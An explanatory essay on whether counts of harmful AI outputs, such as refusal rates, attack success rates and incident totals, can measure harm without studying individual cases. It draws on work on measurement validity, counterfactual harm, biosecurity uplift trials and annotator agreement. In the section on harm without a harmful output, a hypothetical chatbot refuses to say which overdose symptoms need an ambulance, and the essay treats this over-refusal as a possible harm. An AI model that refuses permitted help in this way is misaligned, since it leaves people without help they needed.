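# Whether counts of harmful AI outputs can measure harm without analysis of individual cases

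## Outputs, harms, counts and cases

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly use numbers to report the harm those systems might do, as do researchers, watchdog groups and regulators. Examples include the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot answers, the proportion of conversations that take a worrying turn, and the number of incidents that a database records in a year. Whether such numbers can measure harm without a study of individual cases is a disputed question of method, and it has practical consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They also collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the faults of such tests, more than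 half of them from 2023 or later.

A harmful output is a text, image or action by an AI system that some stated rule classes as harmful, whether or not it hurt anyone. A harm is a setback to the interests of a person or a group, though philosophers disagree about what makes something a setback. On one prominent account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies to AI systems, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. A harmful output may cause no harm, as when a chatbot writes out a recipe for poison that its user deletes unread. A chatbot can also contribute to harm without breaking any rule, for example by giving a stalker his victim's correct street address.

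An aggregate count is a total or rate found by classifying many outputs or events and adding them up. The judge is whatever classifies them, whether a person, a written rule or another AI model.

### Three kinds of count

Some counts come from tests. An evaluator writes or selects prompts, runs them through the system, has a judge classify each response, and calculates a percentage. Examples include attack success rates, the share of harmful requests in an adversarial test that get a harmful response, and refusal rates, the share of requests that a system declines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new version of its GPT-5 model scored 91% for compliance with the company's rules, compared with 77% for the previous version, on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

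Other counts are estimates from real use. The analyst samples what people typed instead of choosing the prompts, classifies the sample, and projects the result onto all users or messages. In the same publication, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Another count is the total number of reported incidents, meaning recorded events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, puts the total in one public database at 362 for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Such totals lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong, which epidemiologists call exposure.

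Combining figures of different kinds does not give a reliable estimate of harm, as two figures from OpenAI show. One is that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, and the other is that the model falls short of the rules in 9% of test conversations. Multiplying them suggests that 0.0135% of weekly users, or about one in 7,400, get a bad answer in a crisis. That estimate is unreliable because OpenAI selected the test conversations for being likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 0.15% also measures only exposure, since it counts people in distress and would stay the same if every one of them got an excellent reply.

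### Reading a case

Case-level analysis is the close study of single outputs, conversations or incidents in their context, to establish what happened, to whom and why. A judge also looks at every output, but answers one question fixed in advance, usually with a yes or a no, while a case analyst has to leave the question open.

Stanford HAI describes a case in which fraudsters used AI-generated video to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong, who spoke out about it in March 2025. They mostly targeted older women, who believed they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband and planned a journey across the country to meet the man she believed was the actor. The account shows who the victims were, how the fraud worked, and that human criminals ran the scheme, using AI to generate the actor's face. A yearly total of incidents omits these details,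 which matter to anyone trying to prevent similar fraud.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools, the raw data is the transcript or log, the full record of messages and actions by the system and its users or tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs.

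Researchers can study cases without a person reading every conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude through a privacy-preserving tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group. One summary describes users who had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with timing instructions, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. The researchers also found users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This method falls somewhere between counting and reading, because it shows patterns and motives but not the details of any one person's life.

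### From a loose concept to a number

Social scientists have long had to count contested things, and they have a standard description of the process. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out four levels, drawing many of their examples from research on democracy. The top level is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The researcher narrows it to a systematized concept, a specific formulation that is usually an explicit definition. The researcher then uses the definition to build an instrument, a procedure for scoring cases, and applies it to produce the scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI, with text that demeans social groups as their running example.

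In that example, the background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demeaning", which is too much to count. So the researchers pick three groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and look for observable signs that scholars of language have already linked to demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. For each sign they define a variable, the number of times it occurs in one output, and they complete the definition by deciding to add the variables up. The instrument might be a team of annotators with written guidelines, examples and counterexamples. The last step, application, needs a population of outputs and a method of sampling from it. If, to use invented figures, the annotators go through 2,000 outputs and mark 24 occurrences in 10 of them, the researchers can report 24 occurrences, 12 per thousand outputs, or demeaning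 text in 0.5% of outputs. All three figures are correct, but some will alarm readers more than others.

Separating the levels shows where a fault lies. Wallach and colleagues imagine a colleague who notices that the chosen signs leave out common slurs. That fault is in the definition, so training the annotators will not fix it. If the definition does include slurs but the annotators overlook unfamiliar ones, the instrument is at fault. And if all 2,000 outputs came from programmers asking for help with code, the figure may be a good estimate for programmers but useless for teenagers. The estimand is the statistical term for the real-world quantity that a number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain that safety testers often decide how to measure before they have defined what they are measuring. They give the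 example of defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", a definition that is precise but unrelated to safety.

Adcock and Collier call a measurement valid when its scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the concept. They apply this standard to qualitative classification as well as to numbers. Someone who reads a transcript and calls it manipulative has scored a case. Like a classifier, that person can be wrong because the definition is vague or because they applied a good definition carelessly.

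### The argument against bare counts

The case against relying on counts alone has five premises.

1. Harm befalls someone, and an output alone does not show that it did.
2. Classing an output as harmful requires knowledge of its context.
3. Adding cases up treats unequal cases as equal.
4. Counts also move with the design of the test, the errors of the judge, habits of reporting and the amount of use.
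5. Counts do not identify causes.

Therefore nobody can tell from a count by itself what harm occurred, why it occurred, or how it compares between systems or periods.

People who count harmful outputs concede that there is a gap between output and harm. Sharma and colleagues studied how often Claude leaves its users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that are not truly their own. They mainly measured the potential for this, because a chat transcript often doesn't show a user's values or later actions. AI ethics measures in general focus more on models and outputs than on the people affected. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 such measures from the computing literature and found that 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (a measure could fall into several categories). The gap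 is less of a problem for incident totals, which include only cases where somebody has at least alleged a harm or a near miss.

Context matters when judging both a single output and a rate. In the worked example above, an annotator who follows the guidelines strictly will mark a sentence comparing disabled people to animals whether it appears in a hate leaflet or among examples of propaganda requested by a history teacher. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for a general assistant but high enough to keep a mental health service off the market.

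Adding up harmful outputs also assumes that different harms can be treated as amounts of one quantity, a treatment sociologists call commensuration. The usual remedy is to weight harms by severity, so that worse ones count for more in the total, but few test designers attempt this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the degrees used.

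Counts can change for reasons other than the one they are meant to measure, and this is clearest for incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw total combines at least three factors: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report that harm. If the total is the product of these three, the 55% rise from 233 incidents to 362 could come from any one of them while the other two stayed constant.

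Even perfectly valid counts would not establish causes, which is why Adcock and Collier distinguish the validity of a measurement from the validity of a causal inference. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations on which users had sent feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released two new models. The new models, a change in which users send feedback, or growing trust in AI might explain the rise, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one of these.

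### Three conclusions of different strength

The conclusion depends heavily on the words "by itself", and it is easy to claim more or less than the premises support.

The claim that counts never measure harm is probably too strong, because a tally of deaths in which an investigator has confirmed the part that an AI system played is a count of harm. Someone who studied only single cases and distrusted all totals would also miss harms that exist only in aggregate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies 1,901 incidents, places such harms in its category for those that arise in labour markets, institutions or the supply of information.

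A more moderate conclusion is that counts measure harm only when somebody has read some of the cases. The tally of deaths fits this conclusion, since an investigator has to read a case to confirm it. Kirgis and colleagues defend a similar view about tests of AI agents. They argue that a pass or fail result alone can reflect a shortcut or a flaw in the test, may not predict how useful the agent will be in real work, and can hide dangerous actions the agent took along the way. Only the hidden actions concern harm directly, but the worry about flawed tests readily applies to safety scores too.

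The mildest conclusion is that well-designed counts are enough to measure scale and trend, but not to establish causes or the nature of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues give a reason to accept the part about trend, which is that a constant bias cancels out in comparisons over time. Suppose a database records one harm in 20, and has 40 records one year and 60 the next. The true figures are 800 and 1,200, so the totals are too low by a factor of 20 but the growth of 50% is correct. If the database instead records one harm in 10 in the second year, perhaps because newspapers have taken an interest, the 60 records represent 600 harms, and harm has fallen by 25%. OpenAI similarly warns that its own figures may not be comparable with later ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. Trusting a trend therefore requires evidence from outside the count that the bias stayed constant. The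 mildest conclusion remains tenable if surveys, usage data or a second count can supply that evidence, but if it has to come from reading cases, the moderate conclusion follows.

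## Whether a harmful output is itself a harm

The first premise was that an output alone does not show that anyone came to harm. Whether that is right depends on what harm is. The "better off without it" definition quoted earlier belongs to the counterfactual comparative account, which compares how well off a person is with how well off she would have been had events gone differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe it as the most widely accepted definition. If they are right to build on it, nobody can tell from the text of a chatbot's answer alone whether it harmed someone, because the text usually includes neither how well off the person is nor how well off she would have been otherwise.

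### What it takes to be worse off

Richens and colleagues turned the account into a formula that software could use. They compare the action that an agent took, $a$, with a default action, $\bar a$, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. Let $U$ measure how good things are for the person, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome and $y^*$ an outcome she might have had under the default. When the possible outcomes can be listed, the harm is

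$$h=\sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The formula takes each outcome she might have had under the default and calculates how much better it is than the one she got, counting zero if it is no better. It then averages these amounts, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened.

Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either treatment leaves 20 of every 100 patients dead, so a count of deaths doesn't distinguish them. But the 20 who die after the first treatment would have died anyway, while about half of the 20 killed by the second would have recovered untreated. If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm per patient is 0 for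 the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

Deaths are far closer to harm than outputs are, yet the number of deaths does not settle how much harm the treatments did. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to measure harm with a total, and also for critics of counting, because reading the dead patients' files would not be enough either. Even if a file shows that the drug killed a patient, it cannot show whether she would have recovered without it. Finding that out requires a causal model of the disease, and part of the evidence for such a model comes from counting what happens to people who go untreated.

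The simple account has two well-known difficulties, pre-emption and omission, where it seems to imply conclusions that few people would accept. In a case of pre-emption, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the account seems to imply that Alice did him no harm. In a case of omission, Alice thinks about giving Bob some golf clubs and decides against it. He would have been better off with the gift, so the account seems to imply that she harmed him by keeping them.

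In the theft case, Richens and colleagues measure only the direct effect of Alice's action on Bob and assume that Eve steals nothing, as actually happened. In the gift case, they treat not giving as the default action, so Alice's decision not to give Bob the clubs causes no harm. If Alice is instead a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and she harms him by failing to do so.

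Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using default actions. A doctor who prescribes exactly what the guidelines recommend takes the default action, but if the drug sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction, she has surely harmed the patient. They propose a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an event harms someone if it, rather than some alternative, causes that person a worse outcome, and that outcome is below the default level. A diner who leaves no tip therefore harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but does not harm a waiter in a country where nobody expects one.

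Neither paper gives a general recipe for choosing the default, and Beckers and colleagues regard the room for disagreement as a merit. But they also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who thinks harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved notions should replace. Two people who agree on every fact about a set of cases can still report different numbers of harms if they choose different defaults.

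### From an answer to an injury

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the harmful outcome a "chain of harm". Safety engineers similarly distinguish hazards from harms, and Rismani and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. A hazard is a condition in which some property of a system has left its safe range and could cause harm, while the harm is what people then experience. By these definitions, most harmful outputs are hazards.

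In the earlier example, the user deleted a poison recipe without reading it, so it led to no injury. Even a recipe that someone reads injures nobody unless it is correct and the reader believes it, has the materials and skill to follow it, acts on it, and succeeds.

It is less clear that the chain breaks if he could have found the same recipe in a library. This is the pre-emption problem again, and the answer depends on why someone is asking. A safety researcher who wants to know how much danger the chatbot adds should compare the world with and without it, and a recipe that anyone can find adds little. A court that wants to know who helped the poisoner may care more about how he actually got the recipe, since a thief is still to blame even if another thief would have stolen the same thing.

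Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested several links of the chain at once in a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions every weekday for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each person worked without human guidance, a protocol or a list of reagents to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to detect and block dangerous exchanges.

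The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they must have received a very large number of answers about how to make a virus. If a judge had classed those answers as harmful, the study would have had a very high count of harmful outputs but no detectable difference in how many people completed the tasks.

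The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These models probably gave these novices a modest benefit, and a large one looks improbable.

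Hong and colleagues considered several reasons for the weak effect. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and watching, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also fail to notice wrong answers, and in the DNA task the models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes more of the failures to the wrong answers, based on a later reading of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It re-examined the part of the DNA task in which participants had to choose the right fragments before joining them at the bench. In the trial's original coding, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make the right product, which suggested that most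 people failed at the bench. According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method.

Success at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figure is a best case, because people who chose the wrong fragments might also have failed at the bench. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". So the process often failed at the first step, the output itself, and a judge who asks only whether a model complied with a dangerous request would miss that failure.

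The trial leaves much unsettled. It used models from mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The laboratory was fully equipped, so participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a workspace. Most participants were undergraduates, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard anyway, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial also did not measure harm itself, since participants who succeeded had produced a sample for the researchers to assess and had injured nobody.

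### Harm without a harmful output

Harm can also occur without a harmful output. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine three cases from a collection of 1,331 child-related incidents. In one, a fourteen-year-old boy formed a sustained relationship with a Character.AI chatbot persona over several months, and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such an exchange can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. A judge who scored each message separately could pass them all, and the count of harmful outputs would be zero.

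They report which failures appear alongside which harms, but make no causal claims because their evidence doesn't support them. On the comparative account, the chatbot harmed the boy if he would have been better off without it, and judging that requires knowing about his life as well as the messages.

A defender of counting can answer that testers could score units larger than single messages, and Jiao and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating whole sessions. A count of conversations that build dependence, or that ignore signs of crisis, could reveal problems that a count of messages misses. This reply is sound, but it changes the judge's job, because deciding whether months of individually acceptable messages added up to something dangerous involves much of what a case analyst does.

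In another case the output was plainly an error, though an ordinary one. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software connected to the cameras at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, raised an alert about a student who had been eating a bag of crisps. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police found the crisp packet when they searched the student, who told The Baltimore Banner that they had pointed their guns at him and handcuffed him.

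Jiao and colleagues list the lack of a human confirmation step among the causes. The school district's timeline contradicts this, since people checked the alert and reached the right answer within two minutes. The alert caused trouble because it had also gone to people whose job was not to check it. Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people received the notification, the Baltimore Banner later reported. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the picture, which can cause a user to overlook the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal learned of the cancellation only after the police had become involved.

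The inspector general also found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. A count of false alarms would give that October evening the same weight as one when staff cancelled an alert and nothing more happened. The boy's grandfather said the boy was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him. The software's mistake was necessary for what happened to him, but the response made it serious, and even an exact description of the output would not include that response.

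A refusal can also do harm, but a count of harmful outputs omits it. Suppose a woman's father has swallowed the wrong tablets, and she asks a chatbot which symptoms mean he needs an ambulance. The chatbot declines to discuss medication, she decides to wait until morning, and he suffers an injury that prompt treatment would have prevented. On the simple comparative account, the refusal harmed him because he would have been better off if the chatbot had answered. The obvious objection, as in the golf clubs example, is that the chatbot merely failed to benefit him.

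The formal accounts do not settle this dispute, but under them it depends on which action is the default. If refusing is the default, then on the definition of Richens and colleagues a refusal causes no harm, whatever happens next. If the company has advertised the chatbot as a health assistant, answering looks like the natural default, and the refusal resembles the clerk's failure to hand over clubs that the customer has paid for. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI system that is generally better than human doctors at reading brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy, which is to use the system.

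It seems reasonable for the default to depend on what the service offers and what other help is available. If so, whether a refusal was a harm depends on facts outside the refusal. Testers count unwarranted refusals, which they call over-refusal, but they are counting outputs rather than people who went without help.

### Outputs that are harms in themselves

The best evidence against the first premise comes from the remaining case. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn photographs of female classmates into synthetic nude images, which then circulated in group chats. The girls were harmed even though they never used the app and did not have to believe or act on anything it produced. Jiao and colleagues class this as a harm to dignity and social identity, "constituted by how the child is depicted to others". Hoffmann places apps of this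 kind under "harm by design", a category for products whose intended use is harmful, so harm requires neither malfunction nor misuse.

Suppose a student makes a sexual image of a girl and deletes it before anyone else sees it. She is no worse off if well-being consists only of experiences, but she is worse off if it includes an interest in whether other people make sexual images of her. The formula of Richens and colleagues allows for either view, because $U$ represents a person's preferences over states of the world, and those preferences can be violated without the person finding out. The second view seems better, because few people would say that a hidden camera in a changing room harms someone only once they find out about it.

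If this is right, the premise needs an exception. When the depiction itself sets back someone's interests, the number of images is close to the number of harms, provided the judge can establish that the images show real people who did not consent. The two numbers still differ, because fifty images of one girl count the same as one image each of fifty girls.

Demeaning text, the example that Wallach and colleagues used to explain measurement, is a harder case. A sentence that equates disabled people with animals may well wrong those who encounter it, even if no reader treats anyone worse as a result. But on this view the harm lies in how the sentence presents a group to an audience, and a sentence that a model produces during a test has almost no audience if only an annotator reads it. The rate of demeaning text in a test therefore shows how often the model produces sentences that would be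 harms if someone published them, which is useful to know but is a prediction about a different setting.

### Outputs as indicators

Defenders of counting have another reply, which covers recipes and laboratory advice as well as images. The rate of an output can be evidence about harm even if the output is not itself a harm. Doctors measure blood pressure, for example, because research has tied high blood pressure to strokes. The formula of Richens and colleagues also has a version that gives the expected harm of an action before anyone knows its outcome. Giving a stranger a correct recipe for a pathogen may have a positive expected harm even if the stranger then loses interest. A small rise in the probability of an epidemic may matter more than thousands of certain but minor injuries.

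This reply succeeds if someone has checked the link between the indicator and the harm. In biology, the strength of that link varies a good deal from one setting to another. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biosecurity-relevant problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results, the novices with AI did better than the experts.

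Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation and estimated a factor of about 1.4 in the laboratory. The tasks and participants differed, so dividing one figure by the other would not measure the strength of the link. The comparison suggests, though, that a large gain on paper can go with a small one in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some of the value of the outputs was lost even before the laboratory stage.

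The link between harmful outputs and harm can also change while the indicator stays in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model gives harmful answers to 100 out of 1,000 dangerous requests, and that a tenth of those answers are accurate enough to use. Its successor gives harmful answers to only 60, but half of them are accurate enough to use. The rate of harmful answers has fallen by 40%, while the number of usable ones has tripled, from 10 to 30. A developer who reported the falling rate as a reduction in danger would be wrong. This could really happen, since Rodriguez and colleagues found mistakes in the models of 2025 that they no longer find in those of 2026.

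Researchers who have checked a link for one generation of models therefore need to check it again for the next, which takes substantial resources. The trial took eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and 153 people, and was still too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds.

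## Deciding which outputs are harmful

Every count discussed so far, of recipes, images or conversations, relied on a judge to decide what to include. The second premise is that a judge needs to know an output's context to make that decision.

The same output can be harmful in one case and harmless or useful in another. For example, a chatbot might write, "You can stop the tablets for a week and nobody will notice." If the reader takes medicine for epilepsy and is tired of the side effects, this may lead to a seizure. If the tablets are vitamin C, it is harmless. In a play that a user is drafting, the line may belong to a character whom the audience should distrust. A nurse might request it for a course on missed medication, as an example of what patients tell themselves, and then it could do some good.

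A judge who sees the whole conversation can tell these cases apart, but a yes-or-no label records little of what the judge learned. A "yes" for the man with epilepsy does not show that the danger was a seizure rather than an insult, how severe it was, or whether the judge hesitated. If two judges disagreed and a third broke the tie, the label is the same as if the judges had all agreed.

### Requests that divide people

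Many safety tests consist mostly of requests that are plainly dangerous or plainly innocent. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the requests in between. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from wholly innocent to unmistakably harmful. One series on firearms begins with the legal steps for buying a gun, includes a question about whether private sales are really untraceable, and ends with a demand for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 versions, aiming to draw 64% from the three middle levels of harm and 1% from each extreme.

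A hundred people in the United States then each rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. The researchers asked them to imagine that the assistant answered each request helpfully and accurately. They gave one example for each end of the scale (the weather in Seattle, and how to traffic children across borders) and told people to use their own values for everything in between.

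The average ratings rose with the intended level of harm, and raters disagreed most about requests in the middle of the range and above. One of the most disputed requests was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A public health student or a person in crisis could send that message, and the raters could not tell which. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different guesses about the missing context, as well as different values.

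The content of the request predicted ratings much better than the rater's background did. Requests involving topics such as harm to children, self-harm and crime tended to get higher ratings, while those involving psychological and social harm tended to get lower ones. Content features explained about 27% of the variation. In a separate model, raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included interactions between them. Raters who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while male, liberal or more educated raters tended to give lower ones. Request and rater features together explained only about 31% of the variation, so demographic information would not be enough to predict a person's ratings reliably.

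When judges disagree in this way, the harm rate depends on how their judgments are combined. Suppose a system gives 100 answers. All the judges agree that 20 are harmful and 50 are harmless, and 40% of them object to each of the other 30. The harm rate is 20% by majority vote, but 50% if one objection is enough. The average of the judges' individual rates is 32%. With a different panel, in which 60% object to each disputed answer, a majority vote also gives 50%, although the system has not changed.

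The choice of rule matters more when more answers are disputed. If only two answers in 100 are disputed, it can change the rate by at most two percentage points. Li and colleagues chose requests that would divide people, so their results cannot show how common such requests are in ordinary use.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually report how far their annotators agree, but a plain percentage can flatter them when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 outputs as harmful, and only 5 of their choices coincide. They agree on 90 outputs, the 5 they both marked and the 85 they both passed. Yet two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

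$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels at random among the outputs. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For the two annotators above, alpha is about 0.45.

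Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch were more lenient about kappa, calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The two annotators would therefore have moderate agreement by Landis and Koch's thresholds but unreliable data by Krippendorff's, though both sets of thresholds are rules of thumb.

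### Harms that outsiders may miss

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how language models treat disabled people. The researchers developed twelve categories of harm with the help of workshops that more than 100 disabled people attended, and disabled contributors could veto any category they did not recognise as meaningful. The researchers then put 175 prompts to each of three models and collected 525 responses. Two of four annotators labelled each response. Between them, the four had lived experience of disability relating to mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision.

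Some harms are easy to recognise, as when a model tells a blind person to check a frying egg by touching the hot pan. Others are harder to recognise because the response looks helpful. In one prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A full list answers the question and contains nothing offensive, but it feeds the anxiety of someone with agoraphobia. A response can also confirm the compulsions of a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder, or answer an ordinary question with pity.

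The annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, and kappa averaged only 0.31. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant. A fifth person then settled the disputes and judged 57 of the 143 responses harmful. The published figures imply that both original annotators had marked 67 responses as harmful, so the same labels support four different rates:

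| Rule for counting a response as harmful | Harmful responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say so | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Both say so, leaving out disputed responses | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Both say so, or the fifth person does after a dispute | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| At least one annotator says so | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

Kim and colleagues report the two middle rates. The three models rank in the same order under both rules, with Llama 4 Maverick worst and Phi-4 best. The ranking of models can therefore stay the same even when a dispute about definitions leaves the level of harm very uncertain.

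Kim and colleagues conclude that people need relevant lived experience to recognise the subtler harms. One annotator had expertise in red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) but no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. Two automatic classifiers detected only 1% and 2% of the responses that annotators had labelled harmful.

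This evidence is suggestive but limited. The fifth rater was one person who saw only disputed responses, and no group of annotators without disabilities labelled the whole set for comparison. One of the classifiers was built to detect hate speech, so its failure to flag pity is unsurprising.

The low agreement on pity and erasure is also a problem for the conclusion, because lived experience should help people recognise these harms. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real disputes among disabled people, and point out that the same guidelines produced agreement on physical harm. But those guidelines could define physical harm precisely and still be vague about pity. Either a contested norm or a loose definition could produce a kappa of 0.09, and researchers would need to ask the annotators for their reasons to find out which did.

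### Thick description

Anthropologists call an account that would include those reasons a thick description. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that a person who winks and a person whose eye closes involuntarily make the same movement. A thin description reports only the movement, while a thick description explains that the person who winked was signalling to a friend, making fun of someone else's wink, or practising. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) made thick description the model for studying other societies.

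In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to generated images with 37 participants in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each participant first wrote requests that combined an identity with a place or event they knew, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images and asked each person to comment on their own set, deliberately leaving "good" and "representation" undefined. In four-hour workshops, the participants then compared their judgments, revised the requests and argued about the results. The researchers transcribed the discussions and grouped the remarks into themes.

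The result was a list of five ways an image can fail. It can show an object incorrectly, leave out things that people expect, belong to the wrong subculture, combine things that do not go together, or carry an unwelcome connotation. Someone could count mistakes in pictures of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower by comparing them with a photograph, and Qadri and colleagues accept that thin measures suit such errors. A picture of women wearing jewellery at a press club shows nothing impossible, but a Pakistani participant said that women go there to protest and that the women in the picture looked as if they were at a picnic.

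Another participant objected that every man in the images of Pakistan had a beard. Any one of the pictures could be accurate, and the stereotype appears only across the set. Noticing this problem took interpretation, but researchers could then count beards to measure how widespread it is.

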